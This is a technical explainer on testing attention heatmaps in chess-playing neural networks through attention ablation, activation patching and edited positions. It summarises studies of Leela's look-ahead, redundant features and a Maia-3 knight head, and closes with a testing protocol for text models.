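Chess vocabulary wasn't a reliable sign of a good move. In rook endings, GPT-4.1-mini's move was easier to recover when its explanation mentioned expected ideas, such as an active rook (52% versus 40%). But those moves were correct less often (9% versus 14%).

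Parfenova treats recovery as an indirect measure of faithfulness. True explanations can have a low recovery rate if masking removes genuine reasons or if they are too vague to identify one move. The rate can also be high for unfaithful explanations, since a model could choose a move first and then invent a specific justification for it.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used activation patching to score the faithfulness of written explanations on two language tasks, and GPT-4o to score their plausibility. More plausible explanations tended to be more faithful, though the sample was small.

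## Testing a heatmap by changing the model or the position

If the pawn on e5 led Poupart's GPT-2 model to play c7c5, the move should become less likely when the model can't use that pawn. A researcher can check this by cutting the attention weight between the pawn's token and the query, by replacing a vector inside the model with one from a slightly different position, or by changing the piece in the input.

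Studies of square-token models usually measure the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the move. A drop of 1.5 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 18%, or from 10% to 2.4%.

### Cutting one attention entry

Removing an internal signal is called ablation. The smallest useful ablation for a heatmap removes a single weight:

1. Run the model normally and note the probability of the move.
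2. Run it again, and in the chosen head set the weight that the query gives to one key token to zero.
3. Let the rest of the model run as usual and compare the two probabilities.

Suppose the colon gives e5 a weight of 0.6 in some head. After the cut, the head no longer adds 0.6 times the value at e5, and its other weights sum to 0.4. It is cleaner to leave these weights unchanged, because rescaling them to sum to 1 would multiply every other contribution by 2.5 and mix the effect of that increase with the effect of losing e5.

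If the move becomes less likely, the head was taking information from that token that favoured the move. If it becomes more likely, the information counted against the move. A heatmap can't show whether the information counted for or against it. In a late layer, neither result proves that the information was about the pawn itself. If nothing changes, the contribution may have been small, or the model may get the same information by another route.

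### Patching in activations from another position

Activation patching replaces a signal instead of deleting it:

1. Run the model on the original, or clean, position.
2. Make a corrupted position that is almost identical but in which the move is no longer good. Run the model on it and save its internal vectors.
3. Run the clean position again, but at one token and one layer put in the saved vector.
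4. Compare the probability of the move with that in the first run.

A large drop means that the vector held information that differs between the two positions and that the model relies on to choose the move. A small drop could mean that the information was stored elsewhere, had already moved to another token, or was the same in both positions.

Patching can also mislead in text models. Suppose the corrupted position has Black's pawn on e6 instead of e5. The FEN lists rank 7 before either square, so the causal mask makes the vector at c7 the same in both runs. Patching it changes nothing, however much the model relies on the c7 pawn. To test c7 this way, the researcher has to change something at or before c7 in the string.

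### Changing a piece in the input

The third test needs no access to the model's internals. The researcher removes, moves or replaces a piece, runs the model on the new position, and compares the probability of the original move in the two positions. A large difference shows that the choice depends on the piece, though not which head or layer is responsible. If the probability stays the same, the piece may be unimportant, or the edit may have had two effects that cancelled out.

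Testing a heatmap by removing a chess piece is harder than testing one by deleting a word from a film review. The king can't be removed, and removing the piece that moves makes the move impossible, so a drop in the move's probability is uninformative. Removing a piece can also leave the player who has just moved in check, which makes the position illegal.

Even a change that leaves the position legal alters its evaluation. Removing the pawn on e5, for example, leaves Black a pawn down. The probabilities of all moves sum to 1, so c7c5 may become less likely only because some other move now looks better. It helps to check whether c7c5 also became less likely relative to moves that the missing pawn shouldn't affect.

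In plain FEN, the text changes as well. Removing the e5 pawn turns `4p3` into `8` and shortens the board field from 48 characters to 46, so every later character shifts two places earlier. The tokenizer may also group the neighbouring characters differently. Any of these changes could affect the output even if the model didn't use the pawn.

Moving the pawn to e6 changes the string less. It turns `/8/4p3/8/` into `/4p3/8/8/`, which keeps the same length and number of pieces, although the tokens still need checking. In the fixed-length format, a full stop can replace any piece without shifting the rest of the string.

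The occlusion map in the ROOK demo by Rahn and colleagues is a version of this test. It shows the change for whichever move the user selects, so the user can compare two candidate moves, which a rollout heatmap doesn't allow. But the map's meaning depends on which symbol replaces a masked square. A full stop marks the square as empty, while a symbol that never appeared there in training could disturb the output for reasons unrelated to chess.

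### Look-ahead in a Leela network

Jenner and colleagues used cutting and patching to test whether a Leela network represents future moves. In their main example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. They asked whether the network uses information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

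"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept 22,500. Leela had to give every correct move by the player a probability of at least 50%, while a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters had to give each of those moves at most 10%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was more or less forced.

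For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred corrupted positions by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It then filtered them:

- Leela's probability for the correct move had to fall below 10%.
- The weak network's log odds for the move could fall by at most 0.2.
- The position could not become much better for the player, since a new winning move would make the old one less likely for an uninteresting reason.

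From the remaining positions, the program chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. This selects changes that matter to Leela but that a simple rule of thumb would miss. (The researchers had also retrained Leela to work without past positions, because a changed board wouldn't fit its old history.)

Patching one square at a time showed that the square that mattered most changed through the layers. It was the altered square in early layers, the target square of the third move (h4 in the example) in middle layers, and the target square of the first move (g6) in late layers.

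| Intervention | Drop in the log odds of the correct move |
|---|---|
| Patch the third move's target square in layer 10 | 1.88 on average |
| Patch the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role, in layer 10 | 0.55 on average |
| Cut one entry in head 12 of layer 12 | More than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles |
| Cut attention to the third move's target square in the heads for that piece's movement | At least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles |

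The first row corresponds to a fall from 50% to 13%. The second row is a strict comparison because it uses the strongest of the other squares in each puzzle.

Head 12 of layer 12 stood out when Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each head in turn. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention weight ran from the first move's target square to the third move's. If those squares were g6 and h4, h4 would be dark on a heatmap with g6 as the query square. Cutting this one entry did more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 entries together. This strongly supports reading the dark square as part of the reason for the move.

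The last row tests whether heads that follow piece movements help the network calculate what happens after the third move. If a rook lands on h4, the test blocks attention to h4 in the rook heads from every other square except the one the rook came from. The test uses only puzzles whose solution continues beyond the third move. Cutting the heads for other pieces, or choosing a random square instead, had little effect.

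Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's target square. It scores each square y by

(U h(y)) · (V h(t)) + c

where h gives the network's vector at a square, t is the first move's target square, and U, V and c are learned. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The formula has the same form as an attention score, because the behaviour of head 12 inspired it. Accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. A second probe then identifies the square the piece comes from.

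The paper summarises this result as predicting the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, but that figure applies to difficult puzzles with a forced line that Leela solves, not to ordinary positions. The evidence that Leela uses this information comes from the cutting and patching experiments.

The results also depend on the choice of puzzles. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply captures on the square where the first move landed, up from 47% before filtering. In the remaining puzzles, most effects were weaker, and cutting the single entry in head 12 had less effect than cutting the other 4,095. The head may function differently in those positions.

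### Later tests of the same network

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes could still find the seventh move's target square more often than in a random network, but their accuracy was low.

The importance of head 12 depended heavily on the type of puzzle. Its average patching effect was 0.73 when the opponent captured on the square the first move went to and the third move went elsewhere. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head mattered much. Head 12 also mattered more in lines that end in checkmate. A test on one type of position therefore can't validate a head's heatmaps for every type.

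Cruz found that head 12 can carry information back from a line's third move even if Leela chooses a different first move. A square that is dark on the heatmap may therefore belong to a move that the network represents but doesn't play.

In 609 puzzles with two roughly equal moves, patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This suggests that the network compares lines, which the original study had not tested. Cruz also found that patching the squares of the opponent's replies had no clear direct effect when those squares weren't shared with other moves, although probes could find them. The study can't show whether the network plans or has learned a sophisticated form of pattern matching.

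In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the network's first choice at an intermediate layer but not at the end. They repeated the patching, cutting and probing tests and got similar patterns, though the effects of patching and cutting were somewhat smaller. Information about the future moves still raised the probability of the correct move, but the network played a different one.

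In 63.4% of these puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last layer's attention, but the feed-forward network that follows replaced it. An attention heatmap can't show that step. The replacement was usually a quiet move, while most of the correct moves were sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's internal vectors away from a preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

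So a cut can show that a square supported a move without explaining why the network chose a different one. A test of the chosen move should also include the main alternatives.

The choice of outcome and control also matters. In *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, the edits for pinned pieces that changed the model's evaluation rarely changed its recommended move. A placebo direction, which represented any alignment between a king and a long-range piece, had a larger effect than the pin direction at the same strength. The two directions were almost perpendicular, so the placebo wasn't a copy of the pin direction. Comparing the pin direction only with random directions would have made it look more specific than it was.

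### Redundant routes from d3 to h7

Lin and colleagues tested the larger Leela network BT4 on a position in which White's queen can give checkmate by capturing on h7 (Qxh7+). The mate relies on White's bishop on d3, which controls h7. BT4 gives Qxh7+ a probability of only 28.75%, slightly lower than the probability it gives a pawn capture.

They replaced the attention layers with units called features, each of which has its own attention weights and writes in one direction. Three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, bring information about the bishop from d3 to h7. They cut the attention from d3 to h7 in all three, and also tried other changes:

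| Change | Probability of Qxh7+ | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.75% | |
| Cut attention from d3 to h7 in the three features | 23.35% | −0.28 |
| Steer the three features with a factor of −2 | 0.7% | −4.05 |
| Make h7 look defended by Black's rook | 9.32% | −1.37 |
| Remove White's pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7% | +3.31 |
| Ablate the feature that detects that pawn | 90.6% | +3.17 |

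(The last column is calculated from the reported probabilities.)

The cut had a small effect, although the checkmate wouldn't work without the bishop. Lin and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, meaning that features with similar functions are spread over many layers, so removing any one only weakly affects the output.

Removing one head at a time can miss heads that affect the model's choice of move. Suppose a move gets 2 extra points if head A, head B or both signal a protecting bishop. Removing either head alone changes nothing because the other still signals the bishop, but removing both lowers the move's score by 2 points.

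Steering adds a multiple of a feature's contribution to the residual stream. A factor of −1 cancels the contribution, while −2 cancels it and then pushes equally far in the opposite direction. The three features write in very similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, so the extra push probably also cancels other features that carry the same information. But it might overshoot and give the network a signal that the bishop doesn't control h7. The fall to 0.7% shows that this direction matters a great deal to the move, but it doesn't measure how much information passed through the three entries.

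The internal and external tests agree on the g2 pawn. Removing it from the board and ablating its detector in the first layer both raised the mating move above 90%. The pawn has no obvious part in the mate, so a chess player choosing squares to test might well have skipped it. Lin and colleagues trace its effect to the network's overestimate of defensive needs. All six rows come from a single position, so they don't show how common such effects are.

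### A knight-fork head that turned out to be something else

Litman (2026), in *Fork around and find out part 2*, tested a head in the smallest Maia-3, which has 5 million parameters, on 100 knight forks of the king and queen. Removing the whole output of head 5 in layer 5 lowered the fork's raw score by 2.94 on average, and the fork lost first place in 62 of the 100 positions. Removing any other head in that layer changed the score by at most 0.14.

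Litman also edited the positions to test each part of the fork separately. In 92% of the original positions, the fork's score first crossed a set threshold after the attention step of layer 5. Deleting the enemy queen, so that the knight only gave check, lowered this share to about 70%. Keeping the queen but moving the king lowered it to 32%.

These edits show the problems of changing a chess position. In Litman's example, the knight move was checkmate even without the queen, so deleting the queen didn't make the move harmless. The king had to go on a new square where the position stayed legal, the king didn't protect the knight's landing square, and the knight move no longer gave check.

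The results seemed to describe a fork detector, but every test move had been a knight move. In *Fork around and find out part 3*, Litman therefore repeated the ablation on 250 pawn forks. Their average score changed by only +0.10, so the head was not responding to forks in general. Litman then compared other knight moves:

| Knight move | Average change in its raw score without the head |
|---|---|
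| Fork of king and queen | −2.78 |
| Good move that makes a threat | −0.67 |
| Good quiet move | −0.30 |
| Bad move that makes a threat | +0.27 |
| Bad quiet move | +0.78 |

A positive change means the head had been suppressing the move. Litman now describes the head as an auditor of knight moves that favours real threats and suppresses pointless moves.

The ablations rule out a general fork detector, but the new description is less well supported than Litman suggests. A "good" move was the model's own first choice, and a "bad" one was a move it ranked low and gave a probability of at most 2%. Any move that the head suppresses is therefore more likely to be labelled bad, which would produce part of the pattern in the table. Sorting the moves with an independent engine would avoid this problem.

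Removing a whole head also doesn't validate its heatmap, because it shows that the head matters but not which squares it has to attend to. Head 5 has a geometric pattern shaped like a knight's move, and Litman notes that the ablation doesn't separate this pattern from the content part of the attention. A pattern's shape can also be misleading. The third post mentions another pattern that looks just like a bishop's movement but is unrelated to where bishop moves become readable in the network.

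### A protocol for a text model

The experiments on Leela and Maia-3 used models with one token per square, and the pin study tested an internal direction rather than attention weights. A test of a FEN heatmap can use their methods, but it must also account for merged tokens, the causal mask and moves written in several tokens.

1. **Fix the choices first.** Pick the head, the query token and the alignment using one set of positions, then test them on another. Otherwise, with 144 heads to choose from, one will probably fit by chance.
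2. **Write down a prediction.** For example: "Cutting the colon's attention to the darkest square will lower the log-probability of the chosen move by more than cutting a control square."
3. **Choose matched controls.** A control should be the same kind of piece, in a token of the same size and at a similar place in the FEN. A second control should remove the same total weight from several pale squares, because cutting 0.40 of a head's attention may disturb the output whatever it was attending to.
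4. **Cut in widening steps.** Cut the entry in one head, then in all heads of the layer, then in every layer. If only the wider cuts have an effect, the information probably has several routes.
5. **Repeat with a patch and an edited FEN.** Check first that the clean and corrupted prompts have the same number of tokens in matching places.
6. **Compare many positions.** Report the spread of the effects as well as the average, and calculate the rank correlation between the squares' attention weights and their effects.

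The position with White's queen on f3 shows why one example isn't enough. Black's pawn on e5 is the only piece that stands alone between two digits, so the position has no properly matched control for it.

The score for a move should cover all its tokens. If each character of `c7c5` is a token, then

ln P(c7c5) = ln P(c) + ln P(7 | c) + ln P(c | c7) + ln P(5 | c7c)

Suppose the four probabilities are 0.40, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.70, so the move's probability is their product, 0.263. If cutting the colon's attention to e5 halves the first probability and leaves the others unchanged, the log-probability falls by 0.69. If cutting the control square only lowers the first probability to 0.38, it falls by 0.05. The difference of 0.64 is the evidence for the heatmap.

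Cutting attention at the colon directly affects only the first letter of the move. To explain the choice between c5 and c6, a researcher also has to cut the attention of the token that predicts the final `5`.

Blocking attention from the colon to e5 in every head may still leave an indirect route through a later token, such as a slash. To close that route, the researcher has to stop every token after e5 from attending to it. The model then receives a rank with a `4` and a `3` but no pawn between them, which adds up to seven squares instead of eight. Blocking a control pawn that also stands between digits would create the same fault, so comparing the two partly corrects for it.

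The possible results support different conclusions:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Dark squares have much larger effects than controls | The heatmap shows squares that influenced the move through this head |
| Dark squares and controls have similar effects | The cut disturbs the head in general, or the weights are a poor guide to importance |
| Dark squares matter only when several heads or layers lose access | The information has redundant routes |
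| Cuts at the colon have no effect, but editing the piece does | The information reaches the move indirectly, or the edit changed the tokens or the evaluation |
| Cutting a dark square makes the move more likely | The information counted against the move |

The test is practical for a small model. Testing all 32 pieces in one head takes 33 runs per position for the first letter, including the unaltered run, so 500 positions need 16,500 runs.
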